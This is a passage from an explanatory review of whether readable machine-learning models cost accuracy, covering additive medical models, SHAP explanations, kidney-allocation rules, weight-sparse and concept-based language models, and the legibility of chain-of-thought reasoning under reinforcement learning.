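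Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked. If a hospital had used the prediction to send these patients home, they would have lost the care that lowered their risk. The researchers could delete the asthma rule from the readable model, but they decided against using the neural network on patients because they couldn't tell what other patterns of this kind it had learned.

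In 2015, Rich Caruana, who had worked on the original network, and his colleagues trained an additive model with pair terms on records from about 14,000 patients. It was roughly as accurate as a random forest. It also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but this time the effect was visible in the asthma term. The model contained similar effects for heart disease and chest pain, probably because those patients also got care quickly. A doctor could remove such a term or redraw its curve without retraining the rest of the model.

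Removing the asthma term would make the model safer, but it could also lower the model's test score. The test patients had received the same care as the training patients, so asthma did predict survival among them. A comparison based only on accuracy would count the lower score as a drawback of readability.

Dropping the asthma column before training would be less effective than leaving it in and editing the term the model learns, because a related column, such as one for asthma medication, could take over part of the effect. A doctor still has to notice that the term's curve makes no medical sense, since the model shows that asthma and survival go together but not why they do.

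### Black boxes with explanations

A post-hoc explanation might have exposed the asthma effect in the neural network too, in which case the hospital could have kept the more accurate model. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, measured both sides of this choice. They trained four kinds of black box (random forests, gradient boosting, small neural networks and support vector machines) on 13 public datasets, tuned each model, and repeated the comparison over 20 splits of the data. They could calculate an AUC for the eight datasets with yes-or-no outcomes.

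The black boxes had an average AUC of 0.917. An additive model with smooth curves had 0.900, halfway between the black boxes and a linear model, which had 0.883. This means that out of every 1,000 pairs of a positive and a negative case, the black boxes put 83 in the wrong order and the additive model put 100.

This gap could be an underestimate or an overestimate. The black-box figure is an average over four methods, so a developer who picked the best one for each dataset would probably do better. But the additive model had no pair terms, and an explainable boosting machine, which can include them, might have closed part of the gap. The study's confidence intervals don't account for either problem, because they reflect only how the results varied across different splits of the same datasets.

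Selbæk and Hammer then tested how much of a black box's behavior an explanation captures. They took explanations that assign part of each prediction to each column, turned these into one curve per column, and added up the curves to make new predictions. If the explanation describes the model well, the new predictions should resemble the model's own. With SHAP, a popular method of this kind, the rebuilt predictor had an AUC of 0.895, almost as high as the additive model's. They conclude that an accurate black box with explanations performs well, and that their results tend to go against Rudin's position.

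Their other results cast some doubt on this conclusion, because the SHAP curves reproduced only about 80% of the variation in the black boxes' predictions. Each curve covers a single column, so it can't show interactions, which probably made the black boxes more accurate. In the XOR example, a network could classify every patient correctly, yet the average effect of each gene would be zero, so both genes would look irrelevant in the curves. A doctor can see everything an additive model does. With a black box and its SHAP curves, the doctor sees about as much but acts on predictions that also depend on whatever the curves leave out.

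This is close to Rudin's objection that a post-hoc explanation can't be entirely faithful, because it would then be the same as the model. Crook and colleagues reply that a partial explanation can still be useful, since it can be enough to reveal that a model relies on something irrelevant. A partial explanation would probably show an effect as simple as the asthma one, but it might miss an effect that appeared only in combination with two other conditions. Researchers can also test explanations. If a method highlights the important parts of an image, they can scramble the network's weights and see whether the highlighting changes, as it should. Some popular methods pass this test and others fail.

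Selbæk and Hammer accept that their measure can't determine whether people can audit or contest a decision. They also left out one dataset because an explanation of a single model there was bad enough to dominate the averages. That was reasonable for comparing methods on average, but a hospital would want to know about such failures.

### Choosing a readable model

The size of the gap also depends on which readable model someone tries. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tests 16 readable methods on 216 datasets, 137 with numerical outcomes and 79 with yes-or-no outcomes. It compares these methods only with one another, so it doesn't measure the gap between them and black boxes. But its results show that comparing a black box with a single readable method could easily mislead.

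For numerical outcomes, the differences were large. Explainable boosting machines ranked first, closely followed by symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula. Linear models were near the bottom, especially when the relationships were curved. A study that used linear regression as its only readable model could therefore find a trade-off between readability and accuracy that would mostly disappear with a better readable model. Symbolic regression did relatively worse on larger datasets, apparently because the researchers' rule for choosing a formula gave up some accuracy to keep it short and readable, even when the data could support a longer one.

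For yes-or-no outcomes, boosting machines did slightly better than the other methods, naive Bayes did badly, and the results of the rest overlapped too much to rank them reliably. The researchers also could not predict the best method from a dataset's size, number of columns or class balance. A hospital predicting a diagnosis would therefore have to try several readable models before concluding that none was good enough.

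### What a small gap means for kidneys

Whether a gap of one or two percentage points matters depends on the consequences of the errors. In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) studied kidney allocation, where they could count the errors. In the United States, nearly 30% of kidneys recovered from deceased donors never reach a patient. Organisations offer each kidney to people on a waiting list in order, and the kidney deteriorates until someone accepts it. They can place a hard-to-place kidney faster by offering it out of order, but this is unfair to the people at the top of the list.

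The researchers predicted whether someone would accept a kidney within the first 100 offers. They trained models on about 100,000 kidneys and tested them on 21,574 others. The penalty was 1 for leaving a hard-to-place kidney in the queue and 0.5 for taking an easy one out. If p is the probability of early acceptance, the expected penalty is 1 − p for leaving the kidney in the queue and 0.5p for taking it out. These are equal at p = 2/3, so a kidney should leave the queue when p is below 2/3.

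The readable system combines a decision tree with 80 rules taken from a random forest. Each part makes a recommendation only when its whole 99% confidence interval falls on one side of 2/3. If neither part makes a recommendation, or their recommendations conflict, the system passes the kidney on for review. In the study, XGBoost decided these cases in place of a reviewer. They made up 6.5% of the total.

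Compared with using XGBoost for every kidney, the readable system's accuracy was 0.014 lower and its average cost was 9.1% higher. Rules alone would probably perform somewhat worse, because the system used XGBoost for the kidneys that the rules couldn't settle.

Even an accuracy gap of 0.014 amounts to about 300 more wrong decisions in the test set. Among 2,738 better-quality kidneys that had gone unused, the readable system flagged 1,920 for faster placement and XGBoost flagged 2,079, which is 159 more. Flagging a kidney doesn't guarantee that anyone will accept it, so these can't all be counted as extra transplants, but a patient on the waiting list could reasonably think the difference important.

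On the 79% of kidneys where the tree and the rules agreed, the readable system's cost was only 4.8% higher than XGBoost's. About two thirds of its total extra cost came from the 14% where only one of them made a recommendation. If the system had passed those kidneys on too, its overall cost would have been only about 3% above XGBoost's, and readable rules would still have decided nearly four cases in five. The hospital can therefore use readable rules where they are reliable and a black box or a person elsewhere.

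As with asthma, the test measures agreement with what people did in the past, which may have been a mistake. Because the system consists of rules, Pollack and colleagues could use a language model to compare all 113 of them with medical research. The model marked 62 rules to keep, 43 for doctors to review and eight for possible reversal. Six of the eight concerned kidneys with acute injury, which recent studies suggest can do well after a transplant. The check was exploratory, and the researchers had prompted the model to focus on such kidneys. Doctors would therefore need to confirm the results. But if the model is right about even a few rules, some of XGBoost's higher accuracy comes from predicting refusals that shouldn't have happened.

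### Expert labour and search time

Accuracy tables leave out the work of building a readable model. In Rudin's method, people study the data, create better columns, train a readable model, see where it fails and try again. Crook and colleagues point out that this takes time, tools and researchers who know the domain. A readable model and a black box may have the same AUC in a table even though the readable model took several months to build and the black box took an afternoon.

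Someone also has to make sure that users understand the columns. In *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) give the example of a bank that rejects a loan because the applicant's "character" score is too low. The rule is simple, but an applicant can't understand it without knowing how the bank measures character. The researchers asked volunteers to rate how well they understood the columns in two datasets. From the ten most predictive columns, they kept the five that people understood best, and they report that accuracy remained high. They haven't yet tested whether the resulting explanations help users, and the volunteers might not resemble the people who would use such a model. A hospital would need ratings from its own doctors, or from its patients if the explanations were for them.

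Computing time is usually a smaller problem. The slow search for compact trees mentioned earlier may still be practical, because ordinary trees train very quickly. With default settings, Liyanage and Thayasivam's boosting machine took about 22 seconds to train on the heart disease data and less than eight minutes on the fraud data, so for tables of this size the expert's time costs far more than computing time.

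### Development time as part of the trade-off

Crook and colleagues propose that the trade-off between performance and explainability depends on development time. When that time is fixed, improving performance on some tasks makes a model less explainable, but with more time, developers may be able to improve both. Rudin and her opponents could then both be right about the same dataset, if Rudin is describing what a team can achieve in a year and her opponents are describing what it can achieve in a week.

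Rudin compares a carefully built readable model with a black box and a quick, off-the-shelf explanation. Critics insist that black boxes must be given the same extra time. If experts spend six months improving the columns for an additive model, a fair comparison would give another team six months to investigate what a neural network has learned.

How much the extra time helps depends on the domain. If a few dozen named measurements contain most of the useful information, as in the pneumonia records, a team can soon build a readable model that is about as good as any other. If the useful patterns are numerous and hard to put into words, as in photographs, Crook and colleagues think it may be better to train a black box and spend the time explaining it. How much accuracy a user should give up depends on the stakes. Crook and colleagues suggest that explainability may matter more in a court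 and performance more in medicine, though the asthma case shows that a hospital can need both.

Their graph of performance, explainability and time is idealised, as DARPA's chart was. To replace it with measurements, researchers would have to give several teams the same data and different amounts of time, then compare the best readable and black-box models at each deadline. The published comparisons report one accuracy figure per model and seldom record how long people worked on the model.

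## Can a language model be built to be readable, and at what cost?

Text gives designers much less to build in than tables, whose columns have names, or molecules, which obey known laws. Linguists know a great deal about grammar, but no theory specifies which word should come next in an arbitrary document, so nobody can wire a language model the way biologists wired P-NET. Designers can instead impose a general form that makes any computation easier to follow, or draw a list of concepts from the text and make the model use them. OpenAI tried the first approach in 2025 and reported a very large penalty, while a company called Guide Labs tried the second in 2026 and reported a small one.

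### Softmax linear units

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues made an early attempt at a general form by changing only the network's nonlinear function. Their softmax linear unit multiplies each value x in a layer by eˣ divided by the sum of eˣ over the whole layer. If four units each have the value 1, each falls to 0.25 and the layer's total falls from 4 to 1. If one unit has the value 4 and the others 0, the total falls only to about 3.8. The function therefore shrinks a signal spread over many units much more than one concentrated in a single unit.

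Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) report in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* that this function increased the share of units responding to a single recognisable concept without making the model worse at predicting text. But a unit with a clear meaning may still have thousands of incoming and outgoing weights, and a person who knows what it responds to may not know how the network computes its response. Later researchers therefore restricted the weights instead.

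### Training with almost all weights at zero

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, lists weight-sparse training among the methods for making models interpretable by design. In the main example, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers trained small transformers on Python code and kept nearly all of their weights at zero.

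They did this by adding an operation to each training step. After the usual weight update, the algorithm keeps the largest weights in each table, ignoring their signs, and sets the rest to zero. For example, if it keeps two weights in a row containing 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and −0.7, the row becomes 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.7. Training starts with all the weights available, and the number kept usually falls gradually over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remains. The researchers also allowed only about a quarter of the values at each point in the network to be nonzero at once.

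People choose the connections that the masks in pathway networks allow, but here training determines them, provided they are sparse. The algorithm still calculates an update for every zeroed weight and restores the weight if the update makes it one of the largest in its table.

A limit on connections also favors readable representations. In the hospital example, a network with inflammation in one unit and cell division in another had the same loss as a network with rotated versions of the two. But passing both quantities on unchanged takes two nonzero weights, while rotating them takes four, so the two versions are no longer equally good when connections are scarce. The limit discourages superposition too, because spreading a concept over many units requires connections to all of them.

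### A circuit for closing quotation marks

To measure readability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing some code. One task is to close a string with a single or double quotation mark, whichever opened it. Another is to keep track of whether a variable holds a set or a string.

For each task, the researchers looked for a circuit, the smallest part of the network that could do the task alone. They gave every node (a single unit, or a single number that a layer reads or writes) an on-off switch. Switching a node off fixed it at its average value over the training text. An algorithm learned which nodes to switch off, balancing accuracy on the task against the number of nodes left on. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 86%. They then counted the circuit's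 edges, the nonzero weights between its nodes, and treated a circuit with fewer edges as more interpretable.

The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one with no limit on its weights) that predicted code equally well. The researchers also removed only the circuit, leaving the rest of the network in place. Performance on the task fell sharply, so the network did depend on the circuit.

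The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. When the model reads an opening quotation mark, one unit in the first layer becomes active for either kind of mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Much later in the network, an attention head carries this information to the end of the string. An attention head compares a number at the current token, called a query, with a number at each earlier token, called a key, and copies a third number, the value, from the tokens that match best. Here the first unit supplies the key and the second supplies the value, so the head finds the opening mark and copies its type. A positive result makes the model choose a double mark to close the string.

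The researchers used a second circuit to test their understanding. The model had to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list was inside another. They found that it averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens and chooses two brackets if the average is high enough. To use invented numbers, suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two open brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, and the model answers correctly. If the inner list is longer and there are 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05, and the model should wrongly choose one bracket. The full model did make this mistake on long lists, as did dense models of similar ability. The full model also wrongly chose two brackets when the researchers put extra open brackets in a comment before the list.

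The explanation predicted errors on inputs the researchers hadn't used to find it, which is stronger evidence than a plausible description of a circuit. But they examined only three circuits by hand, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

Each circuit also shows what its parts do on only one task, and the same parts may do other things on other tasks. The main components of the quotation circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could understand this circuit without knowing the task in advance. The six main channels in the bracket circuit have 283 edges, and parts that the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217. The researchers think this circuit would be difficult to trace without examples of the task.

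### What sparsity costs

If the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Both claims lead us to expect this kind of trade-off. But Gao and colleagues found that making the network wider improved the trade-off.

A layer that connects 100 numbers to 100 units with 1,000 nonzero weights has an average of ten nonzero weights per unit. A layer that connects 1,000 numbers to 1,000 units with the same number of nonzero weights has an average of one per unit. The wider network can represent everything the narrower one can, because it can leave the extra units unused. It can also give more concepts their own units. In the experiments, widening the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both prediction and interpretability. The best interpretability available at each level of capability, called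 the capability-interpretability frontier, therefore depends on how large a network the developers can afford.

Training for longer improved the model's predictions but generally made the circuits larger, and so less readable. This is fairly direct evidence for claim A, since the architecture and the limit on weights stayed the same. But it concerns one measure of readability on 20 small tasks, so it may not apply to other measures or tasks.

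The largest drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable ability, both in training and in use. This is partly because AI chips are designed to multiply solid blocks of numbers. Gao and colleagues give the example of Nvidia's H100, which can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on such blocks and about 60 trillion otherwise. If the nonzero weights are scattered, the chip must either use its slower circuits or multiply many zeros. The researchers expect better software to help, but argue that even specially designed hardware couldn't make sparse models as efficient as dense ones, because it would need extra space for wiring to send each weight to the right place.

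They also struggled to scale sparse models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. Even their small models weren't completely readable. On harder tasks, some nodes still took part in several unrelated jobs. Some also carried information in how strongly they were active, so a person who knew only when a node was on would miss part of what it did.

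The test of whether a circuit is complete fixes the discarded nodes at their averages. A stricter test would replace them with values taken at random from other texts, which should also make no difference if the nodes are irrelevant. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found the stricter test much harder to pass.

### An outside test of single weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested whether a short description could identify when a single nonzero weight in OpenAI's model matters. They considered all the text the model normally handles instead of choosing particular tasks.

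The researchers set one weight to zero, ran the model, and recorded the positions where its predictions changed most. A separate language model then wrote short computer programs to identify these positions, such as one that checks for certain numbers. To test a program, the researchers measured how much of the weight's effect it accounted for. Suppose setting the weight to zero everywhere raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. If restoring it only at the positions the program picks out lowers the loss to 2.002, those positions account for 80% of the effect. If restoring it only at the other positions lowers the loss to 2.009, those account for 10%. The score is the lower of 80% and 90% (100% minus 10%), so this weight scores 80% and meets the 75% needed to pass. The program must also pick out no more than half of all positions, because one that picked out every position would account for the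 whole effect without showing where the weight matters.

| Model | Passed on the text used to write the program | Passed on a new sample | Passed reliably over ten new samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's sparse model, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense, general text | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

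The two models trained on simple stories make the best comparison, because they have the same architecture and training text. By the strictest test, the share of interpretable weights was about six times as high in the sparse model as in the other. OpenAI's model had an even higher share, but it was trained on code, which may be easier to describe than prose. The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% for sparse models, which doesn't match the rates in the last column.

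The results support Gao and colleagues' claim that sparsity helps, but they also show that these models are far from fully readable. In OpenAI's model, 85% of the tested nonzero weights had no description that passed reliably. Many of those weights have so little effect that any test of them is noisy. Among the weights with a large effect in the sparse models, roughly a quarter had a description that passed. Even a passing description covers only when a weight matters, not what it does then. The researchers tested only weights in the layers outside attention.

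### A concept library made from documents

Guide Labs designed a language model around concepts instead of wiring. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and is built so that its output can be explained partly in terms of named concepts. It's a diffusion model, so it learns by filling in hidden tokens and can fill in several at once.

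The company automated the labelling of concepts because nobody could label more than a trillion tokens by hand. A language model first tagged 44 million short passages from 6.6 million documents, producing about 14 million different tags, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog". An algorithm sorted the tags by similarity into 80,000 groups. The developers used a language model to check whether each group made sense, discarded about 17,000 groups, and used the model to name the rest. They merged near-duplicates until 33,732 concepts remained. They then trained a smaller model to recognise these concepts and used it to label about 11 billion passages.

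A language model can give a fluent name to a meaningless group, so Guide Labs asked people to judge the concepts. Nine annotators looked at the words most characteristic of each of 100 concepts, without seeing its name. In 55% of their responses they judged the words to form a recognisable concept, and in 17% they found them incoherent. In a second test on 34 concepts, people rated how well names fitted the words. The library's names scored an average of 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people and 2.72 or less for the names of similar but wrong concepts. The library's names therefore seem good, at least when the words form a recognisable concept.

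The labels on individual passages are weaker. A language model acting as judge gave the labelling model's choices on new text an average relevance of 2.94 out of 5. Koh and colleagues' analysis of bottlenecks suggests that noisy labels like these reduce the benefit of training on concepts. Steerling's developers could make up for some of the noise by using many labels, an option that a hospital doesn't have.

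### Named, unnamed and leftover parts

Steerling's main network is a transformer much like any other. For each position in the text, its last layer produces a list of numbers, h. An ordinary language model would multiply h by a table of weights to get a score for every possible token. Steerling first divides h into three parts:

h = k + u + r.

The named part, k, is a sum over the concepts in the library. Each concept has a fixed direction, which the model multiplies by a number between 0 and 1 that represents how strongly the concept is present. The unnamed part, u, works the same way but uses about 101,000 directions that the model learns without labels. The residual, r, is what remains of h after subtracting k and u.

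The score for a token y is then k·W_y + u·W_y + r·W_y, where W_y is the list of weights for that token. If the three parts add 2.0, 3.5 and 0.5 to the score for "goal", the total is 6.0. As in an additive model, the contributions are exact, and the 2.0 from k also divides exactly among the named concepts, so a user might learn that a football concept added 1.4.

But because the residual contains everything the other parts leave out, the three always add up to the original h, so in normal use the final layer receives the same numbers as it would without the division. The concept module doesn't remove any function from the function class. The restriction comes from training, which randomly switches off parts of the residual and adds penalties that encourage the model to use the other two channels. This is a soft constraint, as described earlier, and that is probably the main reason the model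 loses little performance. Madsen and colleagues also tried removing the residual altogether, which would have made the constraint much harder, but they kept it because performance suffered too much.

They report that the concept module accounts for 87.6% of Steerling's predictions. To calculate this, they take the sizes of the named, unnamed and residual contributions, ignoring their signs, and divide the sum of the first two by the total. The measure therefore counts the unnamed part as explained. If the residual contributes 1, the result is 87.5% whether the named part contributes 6.5 and the unnamed part 0.5, or the other way around. In the second case, a user could put names to only a sixteenth of the prediction.

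The model's predictions probably depend heavily on the unnamed part. It is trained to capture everything in h that the correct named concepts don't cover, and nearly all the named concepts are topics, with about 80 for tone. Choosing between "a" and "an", for example, depends on spelling and grammar, and a list of topics hardly helps with that. Nameable concepts similarly made up only a small part of the activity in Gurnee and colleagues' study of Claude.

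Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the named concepts can also suffer from leakage. To reduce it, training replaces the model's own concept scores with the labels, every time at first and about half the time later.

### Does the cost grow with scale?

Madsen and colleagues' most important claim is that building in concepts adds a small, fixed offset to the curve of performance against compute, rather than a penalty that grows as models get larger. To test this, they trained an ordinary model that predicts the next token and a diffusion model, each with and without the concept module. They trained each of the four versions at four compute budgets, spanning about three orders of magnitude, with four to six network sizes per budget.

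They fitted two curves to the results. For the first, they assumed that the lowest loss at each compute budget is proportional to the budget raised to a fixed power, so a more negative exponent means faster improvement. The second separates the effect of network size from that of data and gives an estimate of the floor, the loss that would remain if both were unlimited.

| Model | Exponent for compute | Estimated floor | 90% interval for the floor |
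| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Next-token | −0.060 | 1.86 | 1.52 to 1.93 |
| Next-token with concepts | −0.070 | 1.19 | 0.49 to 1.59 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | 2.66 | 1.95 to 2.84 |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | 1.94 | 0.14 to 2.47 |

The offset is in the exponent, so the difference in loss changes with compute. When compute grows a thousandfold, a difference of 0.010 between exponents changes the ratio of two losses by about 7%, and a difference of 0.019 changes it by about 12%. In both pairs, the change favours the model with concepts. Taken at face value, the results suggest that making a model readable raises its loss by less as scale increases, and eventually lowers it.

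Madsen and colleagues don't make that claim, because they can see why the small concept models did badly. They used the same 33,732 concepts at every size, so the concept module makes up about 89% of all parameters in a network whose main part has 10 million, but about 4% in Steerling. The smallest models therefore have far more concepts than they can use well, and the curves show this handicap fading as the network grows. A second cost that grew with scale could go unnoticed in the same data.

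The estimated floors are even less reliable. The central estimates imply that adding concepts would lower the eventual loss by about 0.7, roughly halving the model's perplexity. This is impossible because, with the residual in place, the concept model can represent only what the ordinary one can, so its best possible loss can't be lower. The wide intervals are another sign that four budgets are too few to estimate the floor. For the diffusion models, the intervals overlap over most of the range that matters, and they are as consistent with a substantial long-run penalty as with no penalty.

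The second curve, fitted only to the small models, did predict Steerling's loss fairly well. It gave 2.61, and the actual value was 2.72. This shows that developers can forecast the loss of a large concept model, but not how much lower the loss would have been without the concepts. A better test would be to shrink the library along with the network, or to train a second 8-billion-parameter model on the same data without the concept module.

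The comparison with other companies' models can't settle the question either. Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling's average benchmark score is within about 10% of the scores of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. But Steerling differs from those models in its training data, compute and use of diffusion as well as its concepts, so the concepts might account for anywhere from none to all of the gap.

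### Does readability improve with scale?

The company also claims that larger models become easier to understand. In the small models, all four measures it chose improved with compute. A larger share of the prediction passed through the concept module, and a language model gave higher ratings for how well each concept's direction favours related words. The named and unnamed parts overlapped less, and the small models predicted the concept labels more accurately.

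Guide Labs has a commercial interest in these results and designed the measures around its own architecture. Each measure checks something that matters for the design, but some are easy to do well on. For example, the error in predicting labels is averaged over all 33,732 concepts, and the labelling model found only about eight in a typical passage. A model that gave every concept the same small probability, without reading the passage, would have an error of about 0.0022. Steerling's error is 0.002, which may be lower but is weak evidence that it recognises concepts well.

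Steerling's training was also less smooth than the small-scale curves suggest. In the last third of the main run, the overlap between the named and unnamed parts rose sharply. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to a schedule that hid too many tokens and to the model's growing reliance on its own concept predictions. They changed the schedule in a further stage of training, and the finished model did better on overlap than the simple compute curve predicted.

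A more practical test is whether people can control the model by changing a concept. Near the end of the main run, the researchers picked 72 concepts at random and strengthened each one while the model wrote. A language model rated how clearly the concept appeared and how good the writing was, both out of 2. Strengthening the concept scored 1.07 for its presence, compared with 0.91 for asking for it in the prompt, but writing quality was only 0.97, compared with 1.59 with the prompt. About a third of the concepts never became active, however much the researchers strengthened them. The model's training had not included such changes, so the researchers added a phase of training with them to the later stage.

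### Two kinds of readability

OpenAI and Guide Labs report such different costs largely because they have different goals. Gao and colleagues want every step of a computation to be simple enough for a person to follow. Madsen and colleagues want the last step to divide into contributions, some of them named, and they say they don't claim the whole model is understandable.

Suppose both models have to close a quoted string. The sparse transformer shows which unit detected the opening quotation mark, which unit recorded whether it was single or double, and how that information reached the end of the string. Steerling might show that a concept for Python programming raised the score of the double mark. It wouldn't show how the model detected that the string had opened with one, because that computation happened in the transformer layers below the concept module, which are as hard to read as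 those of an ordinary transformer.

By Gambhir and colleagues' definitions, sparse weights mainly make a model interpretable, and named concepts mainly make it explainable. Steerling would be more useful to a lawyer who wants to know whether a model's answer drew on medical or financial topics. To find out whether a model will fail on unusually long lists, an engineer would need something closer to the sparse circuit.

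Claim B doesn't fully fit either case. Sparse training uses no domain knowledge or labels, but it needs a lot of compute. Steerling needed an enormous number of labels, which its developers got from other language models. Such labels will soon be cheap for any subject that existing models can already describe. For a subject they can't describe, the useful information will end up in the model's unnamed part.

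Gao and colleagues have tried to avoid the drawbacks of sparsity by leaving the capable model dense. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with simple functions, called bridges, that translate each layer's activity between the two models. This let them change a readable part of the sparse model and apply the translated change to the dense one. When they changed the sparse model's record of a string's opening quotation mark from double to single, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. Both experiments used a dense model with only four layers. For larger models, the researchers suggest translating only a narrow range of important behaviour, such as deception, because translating everything would take too much computation.

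## Does rewarding correct answers make written reasoning harder to follow?

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is part of the calculation, because the model reads back what it has written as it continues. Because the reasoning is in words, it seems to be readable without the trade-offs of sparse training and concept libraries. But developers usually train these models to reach correct answers, which doesn't require reasoning that anyone else can follow. Chains of thought allow a cleaner test of claim A than most, because researchers can keep the same network and change only the reward. However, the test concerns written text, whereas the claim was originally about internal representations.

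### Rewards for final answers

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the more successful attempts more likely. For a maths problem, a program can compare the final answer with the known one and give a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero in this way. The model wrote 16 responses to each question, and the algorithm calculated an advantage for each response:

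A = (r − mean) / standard deviation,

where r is the response's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of all 16 rewards. If four of the 16 responses are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. A correct solution that a teacher would admire and a correct one that nobody can follow both get 1.73. The only other reward was for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers.

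Training can still favour one style of writing. Suppose half of the 16 responses are in plain Chinese and half switch between Chinese and English, and that one of the plain responses and three of the mixed ones are correct. The average advantage is then −0.29 for the plain responses and 0.29 for the mixed ones. Training will make the model mix languages more often, although no part of the reward is based on language.

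### Legible text and faithful text

A text is legible if a reader can follow its steps well enough to check them. It is faithful if it describes the computation that produced the answer. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) draw a similar distinction in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* and point out that either property can exist without the other.

Suppose a model has memorized from its training data that 17 × 24 is 408, and then writes out a long multiplication. The working is legible and correct, but it isn't how the model got the answer. Another model's text might be faithful but not legible, if the model uses it to keep track of intermediate results but writes them in jumbled abbreviations that only it can use.

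Whether legibility or faithfulness matters depends on the reader's purpose. Someone checking whether a proof is valid only needs it to be legible, wherever it came from, but a doctor who wants to know why a model recommended a treatment needs an account that is faithful to the model's reasoning.

### DeepSeek's language reward

Developers usually show a model many examples of good responses before reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues skipped this stage for R1-Zero because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. Their suspicion is much like claim B, applied to training examples instead of wiring. Reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also became much longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. But Guo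 and colleagues report that the reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one response.

DeepSeek first trained its next model, DeepSeek-R1, on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style. During reinforcement learning, the company also added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. This discourages mixing languages but doesn't forbid it. If a correct answer is worth 1, a correct response with a tenth of its words in the wrong language gets 1.9 instead of 2.

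In the invented example, if a tenth of the words in every mixed response were in the wrong language, the mixed responses would still have a higher average reward than the plain ones, 1.275 compared with 1.125. Mixing raised the chance of a correct answer by 25 percentage points and lowered the language reward by only 10. So this reward discourages mixing only when mixing raises accuracy by less than it lowers the language reward.

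To measure how the language reward affects performance, Guo and colleagues trained a smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, both with and without it. Without the reward, the model's reasoning gradually became less consistent in language. With it, consistency stayed stable, accuracy in mathematics was about the same, and performance in coding was slightly worse. Language consistency is only one part of legibility, since a response written entirely in English can still be impossible to follow. The experiment didn't measure faithfulness.

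The scores of the full-sized models don't show a consistent cost either.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| Chinese olympiad mathematics (CNMO 2024) | 88.1% | 78.8% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 50.0% | 65.9% |

R1 also learned from much other material, so its gains and losses may be unrelated to readability. But the AIME scores suggest that starting from human-style reasoning needn't limit a model's performance. An early version of R1 that had learned only from the conversational examples scored 59.0%, and later training raised R1's score above R1-Zero's.

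### Whether mixing languages helps

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, looked for the stage of training that causes language mixing. They gave 500 maths problems, in Chinese and in English, to models at different stages. A model trained on example responses and human ratings switched languages on 8.8% of the Chinese problems. QwQ-32B-Preview, a related model also trained with reinforcement learning on checked answers, did so on 77.4%. Both switched languages on at most 1% of the English problems.

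Li and colleagues found that language mixing increased during reinforcement learning in another model. They also found that mixed-language responses did better than single-language ones from the same group, which is how mixing spreads in the invented example.

They then prevented QwQ-32B-Preview from using English in its answers to the Chinese problems, and its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points. On questions from China's college entrance examination, however, the same restriction improved accuracy. The 5.6-point drop probably overstates how much legibility reduces accuracy, because the model had learned to reason in two languages and had no chance to adapt to using one. DeepSeek's smaller model was trained with the language reward throughout reinforcement learning, and its performance in mathematics barely fell.

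Li and colleagues measured accuracy, not whether anyone could follow the text. Their experiment is still relevant to faithfulness. Restricting the words changed the answers, so the text seems to be part of the computation, though it could still leave out much of what the model does.

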